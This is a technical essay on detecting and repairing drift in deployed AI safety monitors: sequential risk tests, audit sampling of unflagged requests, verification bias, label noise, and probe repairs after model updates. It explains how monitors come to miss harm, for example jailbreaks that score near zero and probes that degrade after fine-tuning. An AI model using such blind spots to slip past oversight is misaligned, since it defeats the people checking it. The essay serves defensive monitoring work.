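Drift can leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged or even improve it. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) tested a model that predicts income from Californian census records on two other places whose inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, so the size of the input shift did not predict whether the error rate would rise or fall.

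Looking at the inputs is not a reliable way to tell whether drift has done harm either. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits on images distorted in several ways. Of these distortions, only moving the digit within the image consistently hurt accuracy, although it looks like the mildest to a person. Operators therefore have to measure the harm, which requires labels.

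### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas start from a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that records how bad each decision was, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The risk is the expected loss. The operator estimates the risk on labelled reference data, *R*_ref, and picks a tolerance ε, the largest rise in risk that would not justify action. Live risk may change from one request to the next, so the test follows the running risk *R̄*_t, which is the average risk over the first *t* requests. The null hypothesis is that any drift so far is harmless:

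H₀: *R̄*_t ≤ *R*_ref + ε at every time *t*

The operator doesn't know either risk exactly, so has to bound both. For the reference data, an ordinary upper confidence bound *U*_ref is enough because the sample size is fixed. It falls below the true *R*_ref with probability at most δ₁. For live traffic, the operator needs a confidence sequence, which gives a lower bound *L*_t for every *t* and keeps the probability that any of them ever exceeds the true running risk to at most δ₂. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every new label inflates false alarms, just as repeated drift tests do. Betting tests can supply the lower bounds if the risk is constant, and other constructions can if it keeps changing.

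The test raises an alarm when

*L*_t > *U*_ref + ε

If both bounds hold and the drift is harmless, then *L*_t ≤ *R̄*_t ≤ *R*_ref + ε ≤ *U*_ref + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which happens with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂ over the whole life of the test. The proof holds for any kind of drift, including concept drift, provided the labels follow the new policy. The guarantee still holds when labels arrive late and in batches, but the alarm is delayed by the same amount.

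The free Python library MAPIE includes a test for harmful shifts. In its tutorial *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the alarm threshold is 0.130, which is the upper bound on the error rate from the reference data (0.080) plus a tolerance of 0.05. On synthetic streams of 800 labelled points, the test raised an alarm after an abrupt shift and after a slow one, but not on a stable stream.

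The running average makes the test slow to detect drift that begins late. If a monitor works well for 100 days and its risk then jumps by twice the tolerance, the running risk does not pass the tolerance until day 200, however many labels the operator buys, because the average still includes the good days. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error level of each test. With one step a day, an operator who wants an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms has to set δ to 0.001.

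### Why total error hides missed harm

Total error rate is the wrong loss to track for a safety monitor because it can hide a large rise in missed harm. At the invented service, the healthy monitor makes 995 false alarms and 50 misses per 100,000 requests, a total error of 1.045%. When the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, misses double to 100, but total error rises only to 1.095%. A small improvement in the false-positive rate, from 1% to 0.95%, would bring total error back to 1.045%.

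Confidence bounds cannot resolve a change this small. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound for losses between 0 and 1, gives a one-sided margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

With *n* = 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, nearly 80 times the change of 0.05 points. Shrinking the margin to 0.05 points would take six million labels. Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it allows for the most variable losses possible, and the losses of a monitor that is right 99% of the time vary little. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that use the observed variance. At best, such a bound would do about as well as the normal approximation, which still requires about 110,000 labels for a margin of 0.05 points. That is more than a full day's traffic.

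The operator does better to count misses separately. Reviewers already read the flagged requests, so the number of harmful requests caught, *C*, is known. If *M* is the number missed,

catch rate = *C* / (*C* + *M*)

and only *M* needs new labels, all of them from unflagged traffic. This changes the target but doesn't make misses any less rare. A uniform sample of 1,000 unflagged requests contains about 0.5 misses when the monitor is healthy and 1.0 when it has weakened. The sample contains no misses at all on 60% of healthy days, on 36% of weakened days and on 13% of days when the catch rate is only 60%. A clean audit of this size is therefore almost no reassurance.

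*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) faces the same problem in estimating how many rule violations an automated scanner finds. The estimate's precision depends on how many violations have been labelled, and random sampling yields few when violations are rare. An operator of the invented service who sampled all traffic uniformly would have to label 20,000 requests to get 100 harmful examples, and the catch rate would still be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

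### Sampling near the threshold

If a monitor ranks inputs at all well, many of the harmful requests it misses score just below the threshold. Suppose the 985 highest-scoring unflagged requests, about 1% of the total, contain 30 of the 50 misses. With the daily budget of 1,000 labels, the operator can label 500 of these requests and 500 of the other 97,570.

| Where the labels go | Labels | Misses there | Expected to find | Misses that each find represents |
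|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unflagged requests, uniformly | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 99 |
| The 985 just below the threshold | 500 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| The other 97,570 | 500 | 20 | 0.1 | 195 |

Finding 15 misses by uniform sampling would take 30,000 labels. Because the sample now over-represents high scores, the operator has to reweight it. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the misses found in the upper and lower group, the estimate of all misses is

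*M̂* = (985/500) × *m*₁ + (97,570/500) × *m*₂

Each miss found in the sample counts as one divided by its chance of being sampled, so the estimate is right on average wherever the misses are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to platform content, using a model to help choose what to sample.

The upper group gives a usable daily signal. If the monitor weakens and the misses there double, the operator finds about 30 misses a day instead of 15. If misses occur independently, an alarm set at 23 would go off on about 4% of days when the monitor is healthy and 93% of days when it has weakened. A daily check would give about one false alarm a month, so a confidence sequence on the same counts is safer.

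The estimate of the total is much worse. On nine days out of ten, the 500 labels in the lower group contain no misses and *M̂* is about 30. On the tenth day they contain one miss, which counts as 195, and *M̂* is about 225. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that highly variable weights reduce precision, and here they make a single day's total nearly useless. A month of labels in the lower group contains about three misses, which is enough to conclude that the daily number there is around 20 and probably not 100.

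This audit is slow to detect harmful requests that the monitor scores low. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 100 misses a day, all scoring near zero. The upper group looks unchanged. In the lower group, the number of harmful requests the operator finds each week rises from 0.7 to about 4, and by the time anyone notices, the service has missed 700 more harmful requests. The operator therefore has to label some requests from the lower group, even though nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. The operator can also label extra requests flagged by a different kind of monitor, such as a language-model judge, because the two monitors are less likely to miss the same harmful requests.

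### Why old harmful prompts cannot reveal new harm

Many operators keep a fixed set of harmful prompts and regularly run it through the monitor. This takes little effort and no new labels, and the set can contain as many positives as the operator likes. It is a good check on the monitor itself, because the catch rate on the old prompts will probably shift if a software update breaks the scores or if the language model that a probe reads changes.

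But rerunning a fixed test set on an unchanged monitor can't show whether it is missing more harm because its users have changed. The same monitor gives the same prompts the same scores, so if it catches 450 of the 500 prompts in the set, the measured catch rate will stay at 90% whatever people are now sending. With Kramár and colleagues' plain attention probe, an operator whose test set held only short attacks would have kept recording a 90% catch rate while the probe missed 88% of attacks inside long inputs. Adding a new kind of attack to the set helps only after someone has discovered it, either in live traffic or by deliberately attacking the system.

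### When the monitor decides which labels arrive

Most labels come from requests that the monitor flagged, and a few come from user complaints. This makes the catch rate look too high. Suppose there are 500 harmful requests, reviewers label every flag, and users report one in ten of the misses. A healthy monitor that catches 90% of the harmful requests has 450 known catches and 5 known misses, so its apparent catch rate is 99%. If the true rate falls to 60%, there are 300 known catches and 20 known misses, and the apparent rate is 94%, which is still higher than the healthy monitor's true rate. The operator can't correct for this by multiplying reports by ten, because nobody knows the true reporting rate, and a person who wanted the harmful answer has no reason to report it.

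Medical statisticians call this verification bias. A test result affects who gets the definitive examination, and the evaluation counts only the patients who get it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) treats it together with a related problem, in which the prediction changes the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a system that warns of septic shock. If doctors act on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm.

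Feng and colleagues study a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for patients the model rates as high-risk, which prevents some of the returns. The raw data then understate how often high-risk predictions are right and overstate how often low-risk ones are. A monitor of a language model's replies has a similar problem, because if the service blocks a request before the model answers, there is no reply to label. The operator can instead generate the reply, withhold it from the user and label it.

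The general way to remove the bias is to select cases for labelling at random, with a known probability *p* for each, and weight each label by 1/*p*. The audit's weights of 985/500 and 97,570/500 are examples. This method requires *p* to be above zero for every kind of case, a condition known as positivity. A service that never reviews unflagged requests violates this condition, and reweighting cannot make up for the requests it never sampled. Feng and colleagues add that without randomisation, positivity is more likely to fail when a model is accurate, because people then follow its advice more consistently.

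In their simulations, a procedure that ignored the feedback was the quickest to detect a decline that affected all patients, but among the slowest in other settings. It was quick partly because the bias had already lowered its measure before the decline began. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the decline affected patients who received follow-up and slowed it when the decline affected those who did not, because ordinary practice already supplied more data on the second group. The case for randomising is clearer for a safety monitor, because ordinary practice supplies almost no labels on unflagged requests.

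### Errors in the labels

Even a good sampling plan fails if the labels are bad, and labels get worse when harm is rare because people miss more of what they are looking for when they seldom see it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studies this problem, known as the prevalence effect. In its field experiment, labellers missed less when they received feedback on a balanced mix of examples and gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the lower group of the audit, about one request in 5,000 is harmful, so a reviewer could work for days without seeing one. Mixing known harmful requests into the queue would keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss.

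False positives are the bigger danger to the estimate. If a fraction θ of requests is harmful, and a labeller finds a share *r* of them and wrongly marks a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured fraction is

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* shows that when θ and *f* are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. In the lower group of the audit, θ is 0.02%, so the same *f* would produce five false finds for every real one, and the operator would add nearly 100 nonexistent misses a day to the estimate. In the upper group, where 3% of requests are harmful, the same labeller would barely distort the result. The 500 labels in the lower group produce fewer than one apparent miss a day, so a second reviewer can check every one.

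### Adding machine labels

A language-model judge can label far more requests than people can, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human labels to remove that bias. At each step, their estimate of the risk is

η × (average loss by machine labels on the unlabelled batch) + (average loss by human labels on the labelled batch) − η × (average loss by machine labels on the labelled batch)

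Suppose η is 1 and a judge's labels give an error rate of 3.0% on a large batch. On a smaller batch that people also labelled, the judge's labels give 2.8% and the human labels give 1.8%. The judge overcounts by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 2.0%. If the human labels are correct and the examples people label are chosen at random, the judge's two rates cancel on average, however accurate the judge is. The estimate is then unbiased, and the false-alarm guarantee from Podkopaev and Ramdas still holds.

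The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. When η is zero, the estimate uses only human labels. The best value of η is higher when the machine makes fewer errors, and the operator can estimate that value from past data. Using the current batch to set η would break the guarantee.

In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues tracked the error rate of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on several question benchmarks. From step 200 they introduced questions too hard for it, and the running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. Each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled questions. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with machine labels added. The next table gives the average delay after step 280 for different labellers, from weakest to strongest.

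| Labeller | Delay with η fixed at 1 | Delay with η tuned on past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 248 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 239 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 212 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 206 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 181 | 170 |

Human labels alone took about 250 steps, so the weakest labeller at full weight saved almost nothing, while the strongest, with tuning, saved about a third. Much of the remaining delay comes from the running average, which no labeller can speed up. The main experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all of these delays.

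The gain would probably be smaller for missed harm, because misses are much rarer than the errors in this experiment. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the misses at the invented service and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless unflagged requests. In a uniform sample, its false marks would outnumber the real misses two to one. At η = 1, noise in the correction would roughly double the variance of the estimate compared with human labels alone. At the best η, about 0.3, the variance would fall by 28%, which is worth having but only equivalent to 40% more human labels. A judge like this is more useful for choosing which requests people should read.

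### Estimating errors without live labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels from live use. It trains a second model on labelled reference data to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. These predictions are poor, so the method uses them only to rank inputs. It sets one cut-off for true error and another for predicted error, chosen so that at least 80% of the reference inputs above the predicted-error cut-off are also above the true-error cut-off. In live use, it counts the inputs above the predicted-error cut-off and raises an alarm when a confidence sequence shows that their share has risen.

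The share of live inputs with a high error is at least the share that the second model marks minus the share it marks falsely. Nobody can count the false marks without labels, so Amoukou and colleagues assume that on average they are no more common than in the reference data. Suppose the second model marked 3% of reference inputs, 2.5% correctly and 0.5% falsely. If it now marks 5% of live inputs and the assumption holds, at least 4.5% of live inputs have high errors. But the extra marks might come from a new group of users who write violent fiction, which the monitor classifies correctly but the second model marks anyway. In that case the assumption fails, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

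Across thousands of artificial shifts in tabular data, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On natural differences between US states and years, only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts.

For a safety monitor, the 48% matters more than the 1.9%. The second model learns from known errors, so it may not recognise an attack unlike any in its training data. If it doesn't, misses can rise while the marks do not. The assumption concerns false alarms and doesn't protect against this. Zhang and colleagues, whose own method needs some labels, object that such assumptions are difficult to validate. In their image test, a different label-free method never raised an alarm.

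### When to buy labels

Signals that are too weak to justify an alarm can still help the operator decide when to label more inputs. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) proposes a policy for this, with content moderation as one possible use. The policy computes a drift score from the inputs, ranks it against all earlier scores and converts the rank into a labelling rate, so that unusual traffic gets more labels. The labelling budget sets the maximum rate, and the minimum depends on how much error the operator will tolerate in the accuracy estimate. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above a required level, the policy also requests fewer labels when the estimate is far from that level.

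The minimum labeling rate is the important part of MLDemon. Ginart and colleagues prove that a policy that labels only after a drift alarm has no useful worst-case guarantee, because accuracy can fall while the inputs look normal. They also compare MLDemon with this alarm-only policy and with one that labels on a fixed schedule. On eight data streams with three measures of error each, MLDemon did best in 19 of the 24 comparisons. When labels were scarce, its average error was about 20% lower than that of the alarm-only policy, although the alarm-only policy did slightly better where the drift score was very informative.

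The guarantee assumes that drift is gradual, with a known limit on the change per step. In the worst case, halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many labels. The experiments estimated accuracy from the latest 15 labels, which is far too few to measure rare harm, so an operator would have to apply the policy to the audit of unflagged requests and average over much longer periods. Ginart and colleagues also assume that experts answer at once and are always right.

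Cao draws the line between the two uses of inputs more strictly: a change in the inputs may trigger labelling but never an alarm, which must rest on labels alone. Cao proves that a rule which ignores the inputs has a worst-case delay of at least roughly

(log *A*) / *h* + 1/*b*

Here *A* sets how rare false alarms must be, *h* measures how quickly labels can distinguish the new risk from the tolerated one, and *b* is the share of requests that the operator labels in normal times. The second term is the wait for the next label. If the operator labels 1% of requests and a change begins just after one label, the next label comes about 100 requests later. A shift in the inputs can trigger labelling sooner and remove that wait.

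At the invented service, the wait is trivial because 100 requests arrive in under two minutes. The evidence term is much larger. If the operator tolerates 75 misses per 100,000 requests, the monitor now misses 100, and *A* is 1,000, this term comes to about 183,000 requests, even if people label every one. Sampling near the threshold therefore saves far more than a faster trigger would.

Cao's rule also has a second channel, which uses only past labels to decide when to label and is meant for harm that leaves the inputs unchanged. The rule can use too many labels when drift is harmless, because its label budget holds only while traffic looks like the reference data. After benign shifts in Cao's experiments, the input trigger requested almost every label. An operator with 1,000 labels a day needs a cap on triggered labelling and a reserve for the routine audit. Otherwise, a new group of harmless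 users could occupy every reviewer just as a new attack begins elsewhere.

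## Adapting the monitor without retraining it

A repair short of retraining works only if it changes the part of the system that went wrong. Fixing the data pipeline, for example, does not correct a monitor trained on last year's policy. Before choosing a repair, the operator has to find out whether the traffic, the policy, the data or the underlying model has changed.

### Finding the cause

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how much the diagnosis matters. They simulated an aircraft steering along a runway, using a model that estimates the plane's heading and distance from the centreline from camera images. In some trials they added noise to the images to mimic a failing camera, and in others they moved the plane to an airport that was not in the model's training data.

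They ran two betting tests side by side, one on the images and one on the distance and heading. Each test used a small neural network to guess which of two samples was more recent. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance. A right guess multiplied the test's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These average to 1, so guessing at chance would not increase the wealth on average. A test raised an alarm when its wealth reached 100. Either kind of change eventually set off both tests, so the diagnosis depended on which went off first. With noisy images, the image test took about 16 samples and the other test 26. At the new airport, the image test took 23 and the other test 16. The first alarm gave the right diagnosis in every trial.

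The team then applied a repair and measured the model's mean squared error. For the noise, the right repair was a new camera. For the new airport, it was retraining with extra weight on recent samples. The wrong repair was the one meant for the other fault. A third option, generic retraining, weighted all samples equally.

| Cause | Error before | No repair | Generic retraining | Wrong repair | Right repair |
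|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing camera | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The simulation makes replacing the camera look more effective than it would be in practice, because a new camera there means a return to clean images. Hindy and colleagues also knew in advance which faults to watch for. Still, the first row shows a risk for operators. Retraining on noisy images halves the error from a bad camera, so an operator who tries it may wrongly conclude that it fixed the problem and leave the camera in place.

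To diagnose a change in a safety monitor's scores, the operator can first count empty, default and truncated scores. A rise in these points to a problem in the data pipeline. The operator can then rescore a stored set of prompts and compare the results with the old scores. Because the prompts are the same, a change in their scores means the model or the software has changed, regardless of what users are doing. Small numerical differences don't matter. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, yet the probe's false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.

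The third check is to read the release log, because a policy revision does not show up in the scores. If all three checks find nothing, the traffic has probably changed, and the operator needs labels to learn whether the change is harmful.

| Cause | Sign | First repair to try | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt data | Empty, default or truncated scores | Fix the pipeline and rescore the affected requests | No labels |
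| Model update beneath a probe | Stored prompts get new scores | New threshold, then realignment or a refit if the ordering is worse | Stored benign and harmful prompts |
| New policy | Entry in the release log | Relabel stored examples and correct or refit the monitor | Labels under the new policy |
| More harm of familiar kinds | More flags, and a larger share of them correct | Recalibrate the probabilities | The new share of harmful requests |
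| New kinds of request | Misses found in the label audit | Refit the last layer | Fresh labels |

A shift can also have more than one cause. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the release changed both the model's weights and the text that the software wraps around each prompt. An operator who controls that text can restore the old version and see how much of the shift disappears.

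### What each repair can change

A linear probe computes the score *s(x)* = *w*·*h(x)* + *b*, where *h(x)* is the model's activations and *w* and *b* are learned in training. Resetting the threshold changes only the threshold *T*. Recalibration applies an increasing function to the score to turn it into a better probability. Reweighting gives some stored examples more influence when the operator sets the threshold. These three methods keep the scores in the same order, so they can't help if the probe no longer scores the inputs it should flag above the rest. Realignment transforms *h(x)* before the probe scores it, and a refit changes *w* and *b*, so both can change the order.

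Recalibration is the right repair for label shift. If the share of harmful requests goes from π to π′ while each class looks as before, the corrected odds that a request is harmful are

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

When the harmful share at the invented service doubles from 0.5% to 1%, a request that had a 30% chance of being harmful now has a 46% chance. A monitor with a fixed threshold on the raw score doesn't need to change, since its catch rate and false-positive rate stay the same. Correcting the probability matters if the service acts on it, for example by sending every request above 40% to a reviewer.

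The operator can estimate π′ from the share of traffic that the monitor flags, *q*, if the catch rate *C* and the false-positive rate *F* have not moved:

π′ = (*q* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

With 1,890 flags per 100,000 requests, this gives (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.45% would produce almost the same number of flags with no extra harm. Reviewers can tell the two cases apart because about 48% of the flags would be correct in the first and 24% in the second.

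### Correcting verdicts after a policy change

After a policy change, the operator needs new labels but may not need a new classifier. The error-estimating probes in *Regime-Conditional Verification* can correct verdicts as well as detect drift. One probe estimates errors in "safe" verdicts and the other in "unsafe" ones. If the estimated chance that a verdict conflicts with the operator's policy is above one half, the system reverses the verdict without changing the classifier.

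The method uses one probe for requests that the classifier passed and another for those it blocked, because evidence of harm makes an error more likely in the first group and less likely in the second. A single linear probe can't represent both relationships because it has only one weight for each feature. Separate probes beat a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons, and the average gain in agreement with the policy ranged from 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

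The method improved agreement for all three classifiers on both datasets. The largest gain was from 78.7% to 92.0%, and the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. One test added a policy clause that treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that had never trained on this rule found about 12 percentage points less of this content than of the kinds they had trained on. The probes narrowed this gap to 1.8 points or less.

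The policy labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items. Two of the classifier and dataset combinations had started out agreeing with people more often than that, and their agreement fell after the correction because the probes had learned GPT-5-Nano's mistakes along with its policy. The correction also changed the share of safe items blocked, by between −5.3 and +7.0 percentage points. At the invented service, a seven-point rise would add nearly 7,000 false alarms a day.

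Reversing a verdict when the estimated chance of a miss reaches one half is also risky where harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 10 of the passed items used for calibration was a miss, compared with 50 in 98,555 at the invented service. By the odds formula above, an item with an estimated 50% chance of being a miss would have an actual chance of about 0.5% at the service, so reversing the verdict would nearly always block a harmless request. The operator has to recalibrate the probes to the live share of misses before applying this rule.

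The same probes can also adapt to new kinds of harm. When the drift detector raises an alarm, people label a sample of recent items, and the operator refits the probes on some of these labels and tests them on others. The operator deploys the new probes only if they catch nearly as much harm as before the drift and block only slightly more safe items. If they fail, the operator buys more labels, and fine-tunes the classifier only when the label budget runs out. In 100 simulated episodes with Llama Guard 3, each with a harm category the probes had never seen, refitting the probes was enough in 79, and the other 21 needed work on the classifier itself. Refitting was enough in 87 when labels were limited only by the size of the dataset.

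### Why reweighting old labels failed

When the traffic changes but the correct labels do not, reweighting seems to offer a way to repair the monitor without new labels. It gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new traffic and less to the rest. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels. The set should contain the true label for 90% of inputs. If the set holds exactly one label, the monitor uses it. Otherwise, the monitor abstains so that a person can decide.

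The method works from labelled calibration examples, 300 in this experiment. For each one it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, then finds the value that about 90% of the examples do not exceed. A live input's set includes every label that falls within this limit. After a drift alarm, Leong's version gave each calibration example the weight

*w(x)* = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

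and computed the limit again. To estimate the ratio, it trained a logistic regression to tell recent embeddings from old ones. It then forced every weight into the range from 0.1 to 10 so that no single example could dominate.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression perfectly separated the old examples from the new traffic. Every old example therefore got a ratio near zero, which the software raised to the minimum of 0.1. With all 300 weights equal, the weighted limit is almost the same as the unweighted one, so reweighting had almost no effect. When the new inputs were paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage fell by 52 to 73 percentage points. Reweighting recovered 39 points for DeBERTa but at most 1.5 for the other three.

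The usual check, effective sample size, does not detect this failure. It is calculated as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² and falls when a few examples have most of the weight, so 300 equal weights of 0.1 give the maximum value, 30² / 3 = 300.

The collapse is partly due to the number of dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always split 500 points in 768 dimensions into any two groups, even random ones. Leong confirmed this on one of the classifiers, Text-Moderation, by randomly dividing embeddings of ordinary benign prompts into groups of 300 and 200. The regression labelled 94% of them correctly, but its AUROC on examples it had not trained on was 0.53, close to guessing. Reducing the embeddings to their 32 main directions of variation before fitting the regression prevented the collapse. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.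 With 128 directions, both collapsed again.

Even the repaired version isn't ready for use. All of the calibration examples were benign and all of the new ones were harmful. No weighting of benign examples can show how the monitor scores harmful ones. High coverage may also come from abstaining. A monitor that always answers "safe or unsafe" has 100% coverage but sends every request to a reviewer. Leong did not measure how often the repaired monitors abstained. An operator who tries reweighting should check how many weights are at the minimum, and should expect to need fresh labels anyway.

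### Refitting only the last layer

There are often too few fresh labels to train a whole monitor, but there may be enough to refit its last layer. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on monitors that predict whether a robot is about to fail at a task. Each monitor is a small neural network that reads the activations of the model controlling the robot. After every run, the team used the robot's success or failure as a new label and refitted only the last layer.

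The refit chooses the last-layer weights θ that minimise

Σ_k ρ^(*e*−*k*) × (mean squared error on run *k*) + *a*‖θ − θ₀‖²

after run *e*. (The full formula adds one small term for numerical stability.) The factor ρ is at most 1 and lets old runs fade. The second term pulls θ towards the original weights θ₀, so that a handful of early outcomes cannot wreck the monitor. The solution takes one small matrix calculation, and the system does not have to store past runs.

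The table gives the AUROC after unannounced changes, calculated by comparing only runs of the same task. In the simulations, the team changed the lighting, objects, camera position and wear on the robot. In the recorded runs of real robots, the task and the controlling model changed together. The reset monitor retrained its network on recent runs whenever a drift test raised an alarm.

| Test | Frozen | Reset after an alarm | Last layer refitted |
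|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Simulation: ten goals in a kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Simulation: seven kinds of disturbance | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Simulation: development tasks, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Simulation: development tasks, another controlling model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
| 434 recorded runs of real robots | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.656 |

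In every simulation, resetting the monitor was worse than leaving it unchanged. A reset replaced what the monitor had learned before deployment with a fit to a few recent runs. Refitting the last layer beat the frozen monitor in four of the five simulations and made no clear difference in the fifth. On the real robots, refitting the last layer gave an AUROC of 0.656, which beat a full reset at the exact moment of the switch (0.613) and a monitor retrained on past outcomes (0.625), although the team planned these two comparisons only after seeing the main results. That score is still poor, since the monitor ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round.

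A safety monitor is harder to refit because nobody learns the right answer for most requests, whereas a robot run always ends with a known outcome. Refitting on flagged requests alone would give almost no information about misses, so the operator should include the audit of unflagged requests, with its sampling weights. Keeping the monitor's weights close to their original values also matters more here, because a day's audit finds only about 15 misses.

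### When the model beneath a probe changes

A probe depends on the activations of one model, so updating that model can make the probe perform worse even if the users and the policy stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and requests that the model should refuse, then froze the probes and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. With six layers and five random seeds for each, this gave 2,520 completed tests.

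Some updates quantised the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rest fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The operator can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model, and QLoRA adds them to a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
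|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The type of probe also mattered. Probes for private data had big drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. The tests are far from independent, since they come from only two models, and they include layers an operator would not have chosen. But the contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is large enough to justify checking every probe after any fine-tuning.

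Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information that the probes needed, not destroyed it. In 42 tests, a probe trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This makes realignment possible. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds the matrix *A* that best turns new activations into old ones, for example by minimising

Σ ‖*h*_old(*x*) − *A* *h*_new(*x*)‖²

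The operator then applies the old probe to *A* *h*_new(*x*). This requires no labels, but the operator must have kept the old model or its activations on the stored prompts.

Duan tried realignment in 216 tests. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment succeeded in the other 111. Success was defined leniently, as recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and came back to 0.71 would count as repaired. Typical results were much better. Probes for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958 after realignment, compared with 0.951 before the update.

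In simulations by Sahoo and colleagues, added noise reduced a toxicity classifier to guessing, and they describe the damage as irreversible. That is true of noise that differs at random from one text to the next, because no matrix can remove it. But realignment can undo a rotation that affects all embeddings alike, which they also simulated. They report that a third kind of drift, which added one fixed vector to every embedding, did similar damage. This is surprising, because adding the same short vector everywhere moves all the scores of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount and should barely change their order. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from these simulations.

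### Why the ordering can survive while the threshold fails

By Duan's criteria, the probe was undamaged in all 18 of Shire and Kim's main comparisons, which covered 16 model updates. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, that rate at least doubled in ten of the 18. The worst case was a rise from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update of Mistral 7B. The catch rate also rose in all ten, so these failures wasted reviewers' time but didn't let more harm through.

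One update had the opposite effect. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level, and the catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator tracking only AUROC would have missed the drop in catch rate, and one tracking only false alarms might have thought the monitor had improved. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often updates have this effect.

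The two sets of criteria give different results because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It also averages over all pairs of inputs, while the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of benign prompts. In Duan's results, for example, the harmful-request probes had a median AUROC loss of only 0.024, but their median catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

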